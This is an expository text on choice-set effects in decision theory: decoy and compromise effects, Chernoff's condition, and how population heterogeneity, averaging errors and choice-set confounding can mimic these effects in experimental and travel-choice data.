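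People seem to learn about products from the available alternatives. Bertini and Wathieu report three controlled experiments and one natural experiment in which people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when the alternatives were densely packed. They argue that people take a crowded range as a sign that other customers care about small differences in quality, and conclude that quality is worth caring about.

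In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer tried to measure how much of the compromise and attraction effects inference can explain. They ran a standard context-effect experiment and also asked people where they thought the products lay on the market's range from low price and quality to high. From those answers, they calculated that inference alone would produce about two thirds of an average effect for their products. This estimate assumes that people's stated guesses match the beliefs that guided their choices, and it leaves about a third of the effect unexplained.

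Other evidence suggests that inference doesn't fully explain these effects. In Simonson's battery experiment, the questionnaire listed the range of each attribute on the market, and an unavailable battery still changed people's choices. Experimenters also don't choose the options to suit participants' needs. People may be used to drawing inferences from the options on offer, which is sensible in shops but uninformative in an experiment.

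When people are uncertain about their own tastes, it is reasonable for the choice set to matter only if it changes what they believe. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) shows that some formulas researchers had used to describe the compromise effect follow from rational choice under uncertain preferences. A cautious buyer might well like a moderate camera because it can't turn out to be a very bad choice, but she would like it just as much if the shop didn't stock the top model.

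### Comparing because calculating is hard

Andrew Howes and colleagues defend the effects in a different way in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016). Their chooser knows exactly what she wants but can only roughly estimate each gamble's expected value. She can also tell, with occasional errors, which gamble has the better odds and which has the bigger prize. To win as much as possible on average, she should use both the estimates and the comparisons. Her judgment of each gamble then depends partly on the others available.

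A simplified case shows why. Suppose each gamble's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and its prize is independently equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. She can rank the gambles by chance and by prize but can't estimate their values at all. If two numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 100, the higher averages about 67 and the lower about 33. With three numbers, the averages are 75, 50 and 25. Gamble A always has a better chance of winning than gamble B but a smaller prize.

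| Gambles on offer | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 67% × $33 = $22 | 33% × $67 = $22 |
| A, B and a decoy that is worse than A on both attributes but has better odds than B | 75% × $50 = $37.50 | 25% × $75 = $18.75 |
| A, B and an extreme gamble with better odds than A and a smaller prize | 50% × $50 = $25 | 25% × $75 = $18.75 |

The tie between A and B breaks in A's favour both times, so trying to win as much money as possible produces both the attraction effect and the compromise effect. In the middle row, A is better than another gamble on both attributes, which is some evidence that A is good. This defence applies even when the person knows her own tastes and nobody is trying to tell her anything.

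Howes and colleagues' explanation has two weak points. First, someone who can multiply the chance by the prize gains nothing from the ranks, so the effect should shrink as the arithmetic gets easier. Second, the calculation treats the third gamble as a random draw, which it almost never is in an experiment. A researcher who put the decoy just below A could as easily have put it just below B, so its position is no evidence that A is worth more, and someone who knew this would ignore it. Howes and colleagues show that a good policy for an uncertain world can produce these choices, but not that each choice is a good one.

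The word "Bayesian" can mislead here. Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues (2017), in *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*, also derive the effects from Bayesian statistics, but the theory is closer to the rescaling models. The person considers rewards one at a time and uses each to update her estimate of the average reward. The value she attaches to a reward R is the size of that update:

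$$V(R) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_R^2}\,(R - \mu)$$

Here μ is her current estimate of the average, σ²_C is her uncertainty about it, and σ²_R is how much individual rewards vary around the average. For options with several attributes, she does this for each attribute and adds the results.

Suppose μ is 5 and both variances are 1. She first considers an option worth 8. The fraction is one half, so the option's value is 1.5, and her estimate of the average rises to 6.5. Her uncertainty falls to 0.5, so the fraction for the next option is one third. If that option is worth 9, its value is only 0.83. She is now more likely to choose the option worth 8, although she has seen that the other is worth 9. If she had considered them in the opposite order, she would have strongly favored the better option.

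There is nothing wrong with her estimate of the average, but she didn't need it to choose between 8 and 9. Rigoli and colleagues justify the one-at-a-time updating by the brain's limited capacity. Their theory may well describe what people do, but unlike the argument of Howes and colleagues, it gives no reason to think people benefit from doing it.

### Counting the last apple as a different option

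Defenders of Chernoff's condition can reply that it is wrong to describe Sen's guest as choosing between "an apple" and "a pear". With one apple on the tray, he could take *the last apple*, and with two he could take *an apple, leaving one behind*. On this view, these are different options with different values, so both premises of the argument still hold and he has not violated the condition.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this reply into a general method. For each option, they ask which choice sets make a relevant difference to choosing it. If taking an apple from a tray of two is the same to this guest as taking one from a tray of five, but taking one from a tray of one is different, they count the first two as one option and the third as another. They prove that choices that satisfied Chernoff's condition still do after this redescription, and that choices that violated it may come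 to satisfy it. The method also covers the diner, for whom "steak" is a different gamble on each menu.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura propose treating the last apple on a tray as if it weren't there, because manners forbid taking it. This works only for people who never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango but leave the last pear.

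It is hard to know where to stop redescribing options. If we included the whole choice set in the description of every option, Morgenbesser would have ordered "apple pie from a menu of two" and then turned down a different option, "apple pie from a menu of three". The students who switched cameras would count as consistent too, as would everyone who ever fell for a decoy. No two choice sets would have an option in common, so nobody could violate Chernoff's condition, and we couldn't use it to judge whether anyone is rational.

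In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, because it is reasonable to care about cowardice. But it isn't reasonable to care whether the kitchen has a cherry pie that one isn't going to eat, so apple pie is the same outcome on either menu and Morgenbesser's choices remain inconsistent.

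Bhattacharyya and colleagues set a more permissive limit, under which the relevant features are whatever the person actually cares about. The difference matters for someone who sincerely minds eating apple pie while there is cherry pie in the building. Broome would call this person irrational, but under the permissive limit they are odd but not irrational. Broome's limit lets the rule count more choices as irrational, but it needs an independent account of which preferences are reasonable, and philosophers dispute whether there is one. The permissive limit needs no such account, but it makes the rule depend on the person's motives, which can't be determined from their choices alone.

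Either way, as Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. He later titled a chapter *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* and answered yes. Bossert and Suzumura thought that their formal repair could reconcile Sen's view with the traditional theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, since a theorist must find out which norms the guest follows before carrying out the repair.

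They caution that when someone's choices violate Chernoff's condition, either she is incoherent or the observer has left out something she cares about. An observer can never completely rule out the second possibility, because there is no limit to what a person might care about. But it would be just as wrong to assume that there is always a hidden concern.

### Judging people by their own standards

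It can help to ask people what they care about and compare their answers with their choices. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, did this for a high-stakes decision where the relevant considerations are fairly clear. During the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, they asked 2,007 members of the American public and 1,256 clinicians to imagine that several patients needed a treatment and there was only enough for one. The treatment was the drug remdesivir for half of the public and a ventilator for everyone else. Any patient who needed the ventilator and didn't get it would die.

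A computer algorithm had supposedly estimated two figures for each patient from medical records. These are the patients in the ventilator version, with the product of the two figures added:

| Patient | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Life expectancy after surviving | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years | 2.75 |
| B | 21% | 15 years | 3.15 |
| D | 16% | 13 years | 2.08 |
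| E | 16% | 22 years | 3.52 |

D is worse than B on both figures but has a longer life expectancy than A, so D is a decoy for B. Adding E makes B the compromise option. The researchers randomly assigned people to choose from A and B or from A, B and D. Some members of the public were instead assigned to choose from A, B and E. The researchers preregistered the attraction effect as their main hypothesis.

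| Group and treatment | B's share without D | B's share with D | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, ventilator | 38% | 48% | 3% |
| Public, remdesivir | 41% | 42% | 4% |
| Clinicians, ventilator | 37% | 45% | 1% |

Both increases for the ventilator were statistically significant. Because assignment was random, they are real violations of regularity, among clinicians as well as the public. There was no effect for remdesivir and no compromise effect in either version. Heydari and colleagues suggest that people looked harder for a justification when the other patients were certain to die, but they admit this is speculation.

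It is hard to find a good reason for patient D to matter. D's figures give no information about A's or B's, and no familiar norm favours a patient for being better off than someone else on the ward. More importantly, letting D matter conflicts with the participants' own principles. After choosing a patient, they picked from a list of ten the rationing policy they would most like a hospital to use. Three of those policies settle the choice between A and B: treat the patient with the best chance of surviving, the one with the longest life expectancy, or the one with the highest product of the two. Someone following the first would choose A, and someone following either of the others would choose B, whether or not D was there.

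Of the 770 members of the public who favoured one of the three policies, 43 per cent had chosen a patient ruled out by that policy, as had 44 per cent of 494 clinicians. These figures pool all the choice sets, so the decoy's influence accounts for at most part of the gap between principle and practice. Some people who favoured multiplying percentages by years may also have miscalculated. But among those who favoured one of the two policies that need only a single figure, 31 per cent of the public and 27 per cent of clinicians still chose the wrong patient under their own policy.

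A participant could object that her favourite policy isn't the only thing she values. Heydari and colleagues reply that a policy is meant to apply to every case, and that the list included an "other" option, which only 2 per cent of the public and 9 per cent of clinicians chose. This reply seems a little hasty, because people often endorse a rule and still think a particular case is an exception. They would, however, have trouble defending an exception that depends on patient D.

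The defence by Howes and colleagues has some force for people who favoured the product. B has more expected years of life than A, so someone who couldn't do the multiplication and took B's clear win over D as a hint would have chosen the right patient. By that standard, the decoy improved people's choices. But this was luck, since a decoy slightly worse than A on both figures could have pushed them towards A. People who wanted to maximise the chance of survival only had to notice that 25 is more than 21, so if D led any of them to choose B, it led them to make a mistake.

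Heydari and colleagues conclude that hospitals should set their rationing policy in advance and have independent decision-makers apply it. Any of the three policies would stop patient D from affecting who gets the ventilator. The hospital would still have to choose between a policy that saves A and one that saves B, and consistency doesn't favor either one.

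## How differences between people can look like choice-set effects

In the ventilator experiment, the researchers assigned people at random and hardly anyone chose patient D, so comparing two groups could show that D affected people's choices. Such a comparison is much harder to interpret when many people choose the added option. If that option appeals to some people more than others, it changes who is left to choose between the original two options. The relative popularity of those two can then shift even though each person's preference between them stays the same.

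### Mixture models and mixed logit

The usual *mixture model* of a population is *mixed logit*, in which everyone follows the logit model but the weights differ from group to group. If group g makes up a fraction π_g of the population and gives option i a weight of w_gi, the share of people who choose i from choice set S is

$$P(i, S) = \sum_g \pi_g \, \frac{w_{gi}}{\sum_{j \in S} w_{gj}}$$

Suppose a cinema is showing an action film, X, and a romance, Y. Half the audience gives X and Y weights of 9 and 1, and the other half gives them weights of 1 and 9. The cinema then adds Z, another action film, which has a weight of 90 for the first group and 0 for the second.

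| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, two films | 90% | 10% | not offered |
| Second group, two films | 10% | 90% | not offered |
| Whole audience, two films | 50% | 50% | not offered |
| First group, three films | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Second group, three films | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Whole audience, three films | 9.5% | 45.5% | 45% |

The ratio of X to Y falls from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 5, which breaks IIA. But the first group still favours X by 9 to 1, and the second Y by 9 to 1. The overall ratio changes because nine tenths of the first group, which used to buy most of the tickets for X, now choose Z. Ten in eleven of the people who still choose X or Y belong to the second group.

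A mixture can even change which of two options is more popular. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, give an example with two equally large groups and two choice sets that share the options a and b:

| | From {a, b, c} | From {a, b, d} |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 40%, 60%, 0% | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| Second group | 9%, 1%, 90% | 90%, 10%, 0% |
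| Both together | 24.5%, 30.5%, 45% | 55%, 20%, 25% |

Overall, people choose b more often than a in the first set and much less often in the second. But within each group, the odds of choosing a over b are the same in both sets (2 to 3 in the first group and 9 to 1 in the second).

*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) contrasts mixed logit with models in which the choice set changes an individual's preferences. In the paper's own model, how much a person cares about a feature such as price depends on the average features of the available options. Either kind of model could fit the cinema's ticket sales, so we can't tell from them whether Z changed anyone's mind.

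The weights in a mixed logit model can vary continuously across the population, not just between distinct groups. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) treat a model with a finite number of groups, often called a *latent class model*, as a special case. They prove that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

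This flexibility makes the model useful for forecasting. Economists have used it since 1980, when, according to Train's textbook, two teams modeled demand for cars with it. But the flexibility also means a good fit is weak evidence that the groups in the model are real. A town where half the people always drive and a town where everyone drives half the time can produce the same share of trips by car, and one mixture fits both. McFadden and Train say the model can be read either as a description of people's different tastes or simply as a flexible approximation.

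### How far stable tastes can move the target's share

Mixed logit is still a random utility model with fixed utilities, so it satisfies regularity. This limits how much of an apparent attraction effect it can explain.

Suppose, as before, that a share p choose the target when there is no decoy and a share d choose the decoy when there is one. With stable tastes and random assignment, the target's share of all choices is still at most p after the decoy joins. The people who choose either the target or the competitor now make up 1 − d of the group, so the target's share among them satisfies

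$$\frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{target}) + P(\text{competitor})} \le \frac{p}{1-d}$$

The target reaches this limit only if everyone who picks the decoy would otherwise have picked the competitor. At the other extreme, they would all have picked the target, and its share among the two would fall to (p − d)/(1 − d). If half the people choose the target without the decoy, the limits are:

| Share choosing the added option | Lowest share for the target among the original two | Highest share |
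|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 51% |
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 21% | 37% | 63% |
| 45% | 9% | 91% |

In the cinema, where 45 per cent chose Z, differences between people could move X's share of the original pair to almost any value. With a decoy that attracts 2 per cent, they can raise the target's share from 50 per cent to 51 at most. A larger rise needs another explanation, such as chance or a real choice-set effect. The cameras fall in between. The added model attracted 21 per cent, so the limit was 63 per cent, and the middle model's share of the original pair was 72 per cent, little more than one standard error above it.

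If people's tastes were stable, patient B could have received at most 39 per cent of the public's choices of A or B for the ventilator, but B received 49 per cent.

The limit applies to the true shares in the population, which an experiment only estimates. With 100 people in each group and an even split, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a rise from 50 to 55 per cent could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 1,250 people per group. The limit also depends on random assignment or something equivalent, since customers of different shops, for example, may have different tastes.

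A shift inside the limits could still be a real effect, but the shares can't establish that. This affects much of the published evidence. *Where are the context effects?*, a conference summary of a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, reports that the attraction, similarity and compromise effects all reliably change the relative shares of the original options. But the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected an option's share of all choices, the share that regularity restricts.

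### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose a café owner counts 300 coffees and 300 teas over six weeks, decides that her customers have no preference, and takes coffee off the menu. She loses half her business, because half the customers drank only coffee. *Betrayed by averaging*, by the psychologist Richard Morey for the Psychonomic Society, uses this story to explain how an average can describe a group accurately without describing anyone in it.

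In *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research*, Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000) showed that apparent context effects in choice experiments can come from hidden groups of people with strong preferences for particular attributes, even when no group shows any context effect. They also warned that popular statistical tests can miss these groups.

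Four cars make this easy to see:

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| C | $30,000 | 40 |
| A | $25,000 | 35 |
| B | $20,000 | 30 |
| D | $15,000 | 25 |

In a simple example, half of all buyers always choose the most efficient car available and the other half always choose the cheapest. Car A is more efficient than car B, but B is cheaper. When the third option is C, which is more efficient than both, the first half choose C, the second half choose B and nobody chooses A. When the third option is D, which is cheaper than both, the first half choose A, the second half choose D and nobody chooses B. Replacing C with D reverses the popularity of A and B, even though no buyer's preference between them has changed.

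Strong tastes for a single attribute produce the same pattern as the similarity effect, because the added car takes buyers from whichever original car it resembles. They also work against the compromise effect, because buyers who care about only one attribute have no reason to pick the middle car. Averaging across buyers can therefore hide choice-set effects as well as create the appearance of them.

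In *The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects*, Liew, Howe and Little (2016) repeated two earlier experiments and found both strong tastes and a hidden effect. In one experiment, people read about three suspects and had to say who was guilty. Each suspect had two ratings, one for the strength of each eyewitness's testimony against him. These ratings played the same role as price and fuel economy, so one suspect could be a compromise between the other two.

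On average, people chose the three suspects about equally often in the test of the compromise effect, which suggests that there was no effect. Liew and colleagues then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of choice, and found six clusters, none of which resembled the average. One showed a strong compromise effect, one favoured the suspect at one extreme, and the other four favoured the suspect at the opposite extreme.

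Across the two experiments, people generally did not show all three effects. Some showed the similarity effect or the compromise effect but not both, and many relied so heavily on one attribute that it affected their choices far more than the choice set did. If the three effects mostly occur in different people, a theory doesn't need to produce all of them with the same settings. This weakens the case for theories such as decision field theory, which gained much of their appeal by producing all three at once. The six clusters may not be six distinct kinds of people, though, because a clustering method can also divide a continuous range of tastes into groups.

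### The relative share of the target

Many recent experiments use two sets of three options instead of showing people the original pair on its own. Each set adds a different third option to the pair, making A the target in one set and B the target in the other, so any general preference for A or B should cancel out. Researchers usually summarise the results with the *relative share of the target*, the measure from the repulsion experiment that leaves out choices of the third option. Without a choice-set effect, it should average one half across the two sets.

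Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, found a flaw in the way researchers often calculate it. Suppose someone makes these choices among the cars:

| | Chose A | Chose B | Target | Target's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set with C | 30 times | 20 times | A | 60% |
| Set with D | 15 times | 10 times | B | 40% |

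She prefers A to B by 3 to 2 in both sets, so her choices satisfy IIA. The target's share of the choices of A or B is 60 per cent in the set with C and 40 per cent in the set with D. The average is 50 per cent, which correctly shows no compromise effect. The usual method adds up the counts first. It divides the 40 choices of a target by the 75 choices of a target or competitor and gets 53 per cent, which wrongly suggests a small compromise effect. The set with C counts for twice as much as the set with D because it produced twice as many choices of A or B.

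Strong tastes can make this error large. Take someone who cares a lot about fuel economy, with weights of 12 for C, 3 for A and 1 for B, and who never picks D. In 80 choices from each set, we would expect her to pick A 15 times and B 5 times when C is available, and A 60 times and B 20 times when D is. A test of the similarity effect counts choices of the target, the car less like the added one, which is B in the first set and A in the second. Pooling the two sets gives 65 choices of the target out of 100 choices of A or B, which looks like a strong similarity effect. Calculating the target's share separately for each set gives 25 and 75 per cent, which average to 50 per cent.

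The remedy is to calculate the relative share within each set and give both sets equal weight. Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five published experiments that each tested all three effects, and the two methods disagreed in 4 of the 15 cases. Two similarity effects and one compromise effect disappeared with equal weights, and another compromise effect appeared. All five conclusions about the attraction effect stayed the same, as we would expect if few people choose a dominated decoy. With equal weights, the attraction effect was present in four of the experiments, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one.

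Even with equal weights, differences between people can look like a choice-set effect. The relative share tests for IIA, and the combined choices of groups with different preferences can violate IIA although each group satisfies it. In Corrêa and colleagues' example, with b as the target in the first set and a in the second, the corrected formula gives a relative share of 64 per cent for the combined shares, but neither group shows any effect. The relative share therefore has to be calculated from each person's own choices.

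To test regularity, Katsimpokis and colleagues propose the *absolute share of the target*, which includes choices of the decoy in the total. If regularity holds, A's share in the set that favours it can't exceed its share p in the pair, and B's share in the other set can't exceed 1 − p. The average of the two therefore can't exceed one half, so the test doesn't need data on choices from the pair alone. In Corrêa and colleagues' example the average is 43 per cent, so the test doesn't falsely indicate a violation.

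By this stricter measure, three of four experiments that had reported an attraction effect still showed one. The exception was a perceptual task by Trueblood and colleagues, in which people judged which of three rectangles was largest. Katsimpokis and colleagues also reanalysed two versions of the experiment in which Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling had reported a repulsion effect in 2018, and the effect disappeared in both.

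### Giving the same people several choice sets

The most direct way to rule out differences between people is to have each person choose from more than one set. Suppose everyone chooses once with a decoy for A and once with a decoy for B. Picking A both times or B both times mostly reflects a person's tastes, so the people who switch are more informative. Some pick A when the decoy favours A and B when it favours B, and others do the opposite.

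If everyone obeys IIA and makes the two choices independently, the two kinds of switch should be equally common, whatever mixture of tastes the population has. Corrêa and colleagues' example shows why:

| | Picks b from {a, b, c} and a from {a, b, d} | Picks a from {a, b, c} and b from {a, b, d} |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% × 20% = 12% | 40% × 30% = 12% |
| Second group | 1% × 90% = 0.9% | 9% × 10% = 0.9% |
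| Both together | 6.45% | 6.45% |

The combined shares suggested a large reversal, but counting the switches correctly shows no effect. If one kind of switch were clearly more common, at least some people would have violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). That still wouldn't prove that their preferences depended on the choice set, because a commuter with fixed utilities can violate IIA when a blue bus is added to a choice that already includes a red one.

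*People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* counts switches in line with the attraction effect separately from other switches. Among people from the general population, those with more autistic traits made fewer switches in line with the effect. The difference was small (0.22 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant, and both groups showed a clear attraction effect. People may therefore differ in how strongly a decoy affects them, as well as in their tastes.

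The reanalysis by Katsimpokis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In all five experiments, people who showed a stronger attraction effect tended to show a stronger compromise effect, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55.

People asked about several sets may remember an earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, or guess what the researcher is looking for. Noguchi and Stewart gave each participant three choices from pairs and three from sets designed to produce the three effects, along with two check questions, all in random order. This limits fatigue and makes earlier answers harder to remember. But one choice of each kind can't show whether a particular person's answer reflects a stable taste, a choice-set effect or a momentary lapse.

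### Checking whether people are alike

Another approach is to test whether people differ enough to explain such an effect. Corrêa and colleagues did this after finding that people's judgments of which foods look most alike violated IIA. In one question, people were more likely to choose a kiwi over a raspberry when the third option was a strawberry than when it was a pear. A mixture of people who judge by colour and people who judge by something else might produce this pattern.

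One study took 148 people's answers to a set of randomly generated questions and calculated how surprising each person's answers were, given how often people in general chose each option. If everyone answers from the same probabilities, nobody's answers should be much more surprising than anyone else's. The gap between the most and least surprising person was significantly larger than expected (p = 0.03), but no longer was after the researchers removed one unusual participant (p = 0.27). They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous and that context effects probably caused the violations of IIA.

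This test would miss the split in the cinema audience. When X and Y are equally popular overall, either choice is equally surprising, so an action fan and a romance fan get the same score however strong their tastes are. Although the test is good at finding a few odd individuals, it is bad at finding the large groups with opposite tastes that a mixture needs to break IIA. Corrêa and colleagues' remark that similarity is less subjective than preference is a better argument, though it makes differences between people unlikely rather than impossible.

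### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* simultaneously estimates each person's tendencies and how much those tendencies vary across the population. It is a compromise between averaging everyone, which hides the differences, and analysing each person separately, which is unreliable when each person has made only a few choices.

In the model that Katsimpokis and colleagues use, each person has their own probability of choosing the target over the competitor in each set, and the model estimates the centre and width of the distribution of these probabilities from the data. Suppose the distribution is centred on 50 per cent and carries as much weight as five choices. The estimate is then 77 per cent for someone who picks the target 9 times out of 10 and 88 per cent for someone who picks it 90 times out of 100, because a high share in only ten choices could more easily be due to chance.

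The assumed shape of the curve can determine answers that should come from the data. Haaf and Rouder (2018), in *Some do and some don't?*, discuss the common assumption that people vary gradually around an average. Their example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and are slower when the word spells a different colour. If the average delay is 50 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 30, a bell curve implies that about 5 per cent of people are faster when the word and the colour conflict, whether or not anyone like that exists. A bell curve fitted to the suspects experiment would likewise fail to separate the cluster with a strong compromise effect from the rest.

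Hierarchical models can also go wrong when a person's tastes affect how many useful choices she makes. The buyer who loves fuel economy usually picks C when it is available. This leaves few choices between A and B from her in that set, so the model pulls her estimate towards everyone else's. People who care more about price then have more influence on that set's average, and the opposite happens in the set with D. This could bring back some of the bias that equal weights were meant to remove. Katsimpokis and colleagues' simulations don't show how serious this problem is, because they varied the number of choices separately from people's tastes. Researchers can reduce it by collecting more choices from each person or by using added options that few people pick.

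## When different people are offered different options

Differences in taste can't make a population violate regularity if the same mix of people faces every choice set. Experimenters can ensure this by assigning the sets at random, but outside experiments, people's options tend to depend on who they are. A shop stocks what its regulars buy, a household without a car can't drive to work, and an online retailer picks products to suit each visitor.

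*Choice set confounding* is the bias that arises when people with different preferences face different choice sets. A researcher who compares choices from two sets is then also comparing two groups of people. The bias doesn't arise if everyone has the same tastes or if choice sets are assigned at random, because every set then goes to the same mix of tastes.

### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues, who gave the problem its name, illustrate it with people choosing a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25 per cent of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick the dog 75 per cent of the time. Some people can also choose a fish, but nobody wants one, so it changes neither figure. However, only a quarter of the cat people see the fish, compared with three quarters of the dog people. In a population of 1,600, the choices come out like this:

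| | Offered cat or dog | Picked the dog | Offered cat, dog or fish | Picked the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cat people | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,200 dog people | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| Everyone | 600 | 300 (50%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

If everyone had faced both sets, 62.5 per cent would have picked the dog each time. In the bottom row, the dog's share is 50 per cent without the fish and 70 per cent with it, because dog people make up half of those who didn't see the fish and nine tenths of those who did. Someone who saw only that row would think that adding the fish had raised the dog's share, which would look like a very strong attraction effect and a 20-point violation of regularity.

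Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounding can produce any system of choice probabilities, even when everyone follows the logit model with weights that never change. In their construction, each choice set has its own group of people, who see only that set and whose weights equal the desired probabilities. For example, suppose the people who see {A, B} have weights of 75 and 25, and different people who see {A, B, C} have weights of 80, 15 and 5. In the pooled data, A's share is 75 per cent without C and 80 per cent with it, even though C takes 5 per cent and nobody's preferences have changed.

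The same construction works for pairs. If one group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, and each group answers only the question about its own pair, the pooled answers form a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) deals with experiments on pairs in which people have different tastes and each person may answer only some of the questions because time or money is short.

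A logit model whose utilities vary freely from set to set can also fit anything, so at least two explanations always fit the pooled choices perfectly. One is that the options change people's preferences, and another is that different people see different options. Collecting more choices of the same kind won't show which is right.

### Two models in which utility depends on the set

Researchers usually look for choice-set effects in existing data by fitting a model that allows for them and checking whether it does better than the plain logit. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, introduced the *context-dependent random utility model*. It gives every ordered pair of options a number, u_xz, for how much the presence of option z raises or lowers the utility of option x. The probability of choosing x from set S is then

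$$P(x, S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

The model adds up the effects of the other options and ignores any extra effect that two options might have together. This keeps the number of parameters manageable. With eight options, the model has 55 free parameters, compared with 7 for the logit and 769 for a model with no restrictions.

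In the pet data, the odds of choosing the dog over the cat are 1:1 without the fish and 7:3 with it. The model fits this exactly if the fish raises the dog's utility by 0.85 more than it raises the cat's, since exp(0.85) is about 7/3.

The *linear context logit*, by Tomlinson and Benson, works with features such as price, so it can also make predictions about options that nobody has seen before. Each feature has a basic importance, and the average features of the choice set adjust it:

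$$P(i, S) = \frac{\exp\left([\theta + A\bar{x}_S] \cdot x_i\right)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp\left([\theta + A\bar{x}_S] \cdot x_j\right)}$$

Here x_i lists the features of option i, θ lists their basic importance, and x̄_S lists each feature's average across the set. The matrix A determines how much each average changes the importance of each feature. If every entry in A is zero, the model is the ordinary logit.

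Tomlinson and Benson give an example with restaurants scored on price, speed of service and choice of wine. Burger Express scores −1, 2 and −1, and Steak Deluxe scores 1, 0 and 1. The basic importance of the three features is −1, 1 and 1. When the average price in the set rises by one unit, speed becomes one unit less important and wine one unit more important. With only these two restaurants, the average price is zero, and the diner chooses the burger 88 per cent of the time and the steak 12 per cent. Adding Château Caviar, which scores 1, −3 and 2, raises the average price to a third, and the shares become 56 per cent for the burger, 29 for the steak and 15 for the caviar. The steak's share more than doubles because the higher average price makes the diner care more about wine and less about speed.

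But suppose the restaurants are in different parts of a city. Diners who can choose Château Caviar are mostly in a rich district, and perhaps people there already cared more about wine. The average price of the set would then predict their tastes without affecting them, and the formula would fit just as well.

Tomlinson and colleagues show that confounding can also lead to the context-dependent model. Suppose a person's utility for an option depends on how well its features match her traits, which the researcher can't observe. If a retailer picked the options to suit her, each one is a clue to those traits. When the best guess about her traits is a sum of these clues, the predicted utility of x is a sum with one term for each option in the set, which is the formula above. The number 0.85 could mean that seeing a fish makes people like dogs more, or that people who see a fish are more likely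 to be dog people.

Either way, the model is useful for predicting what the next customer will choose if the shop keeps deciding what to show people in the same way. It can fail when the sets change. For example, if every customer saw the fish, the model would predict that 70 per cent would pick a dog, but only 62.5 per cent would.

### Adding the choosers' characteristics

Seshadri and colleagues assumed that a single person makes all the choices. They applied their model to two widely used datasets on travel around San Francisco, one of trips to work and one of shopping trips, and strongly rejected IIA in both. But the datasets contain thousands of trips by people in very different circumstances, which affect both the kinds of transport they can use and the kinds they prefer. The data are therefore a natural place to look for confounding.

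Tomlinson and colleagues measured how much context terms improve a model's fit, both with and without information about the travellers. They used the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices people actually made. A gain of 5 points means the observed choices are about 150 times as probable under the better model.

Adding the context terms improved the fit by 85 points in one dataset and 96 in the other when the model left out the travellers' characteristics. When the model included those characteristics, the gains fell to 20 and 29 points and were no longer statistically significant. Extra parameters improve the fit by about half a point each on average, even when they describe nothing real. With eight options, the full context-dependent model has 48 more parameters than the logit, so we would expect it to gain about 24 points by chance.

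Differences between travellers therefore explain most of the apparent influence of the available transport. The result doesn't rule out a real influence, because if car ownership largely determines whether someone can drive, a model that includes car ownership will absorb any effect of having that option. But these data can be explained without such an effect.

In hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, by contrast, the gain from the context terms barely changed, from 2,345 points without the searchers' characteristics to 2,294 with them. Real choice-set effects could explain this, but so could differences between travellers that the records don't include. Tomlinson and Benson had found that people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had higher star ratings. But a traveller who searches for luxury will see highly rated hotels and book an expensive one whether or not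 the list affects her. The researchers described their findings only as correlations that could motivate experiments.

Researchers have continued to fit context models without this check. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that can include effects of two, three or more options at once. They fitted it to the same San Francisco trips, using only each traveller's options and choice, and took its better fit as evidence that modelling context effects is valuable. Given the earlier result, a better fit to those data is weak evidence of that.

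Their interpretation of the network has a related problem. In an invented soft-drinks market, half of the customers want a cola whenever both colas and other drinks are available, and nearly all of them prefer Pepsi to Coke. These customers could have fixed preferences and buy less Coke when Pepsi is available because they like Pepsi more, just as the commuter takes the red bus less often when there is also a blue one. Yet Zhang and colleagues interpret the fitted model as showing that Pepsi lowers Coke's utility.

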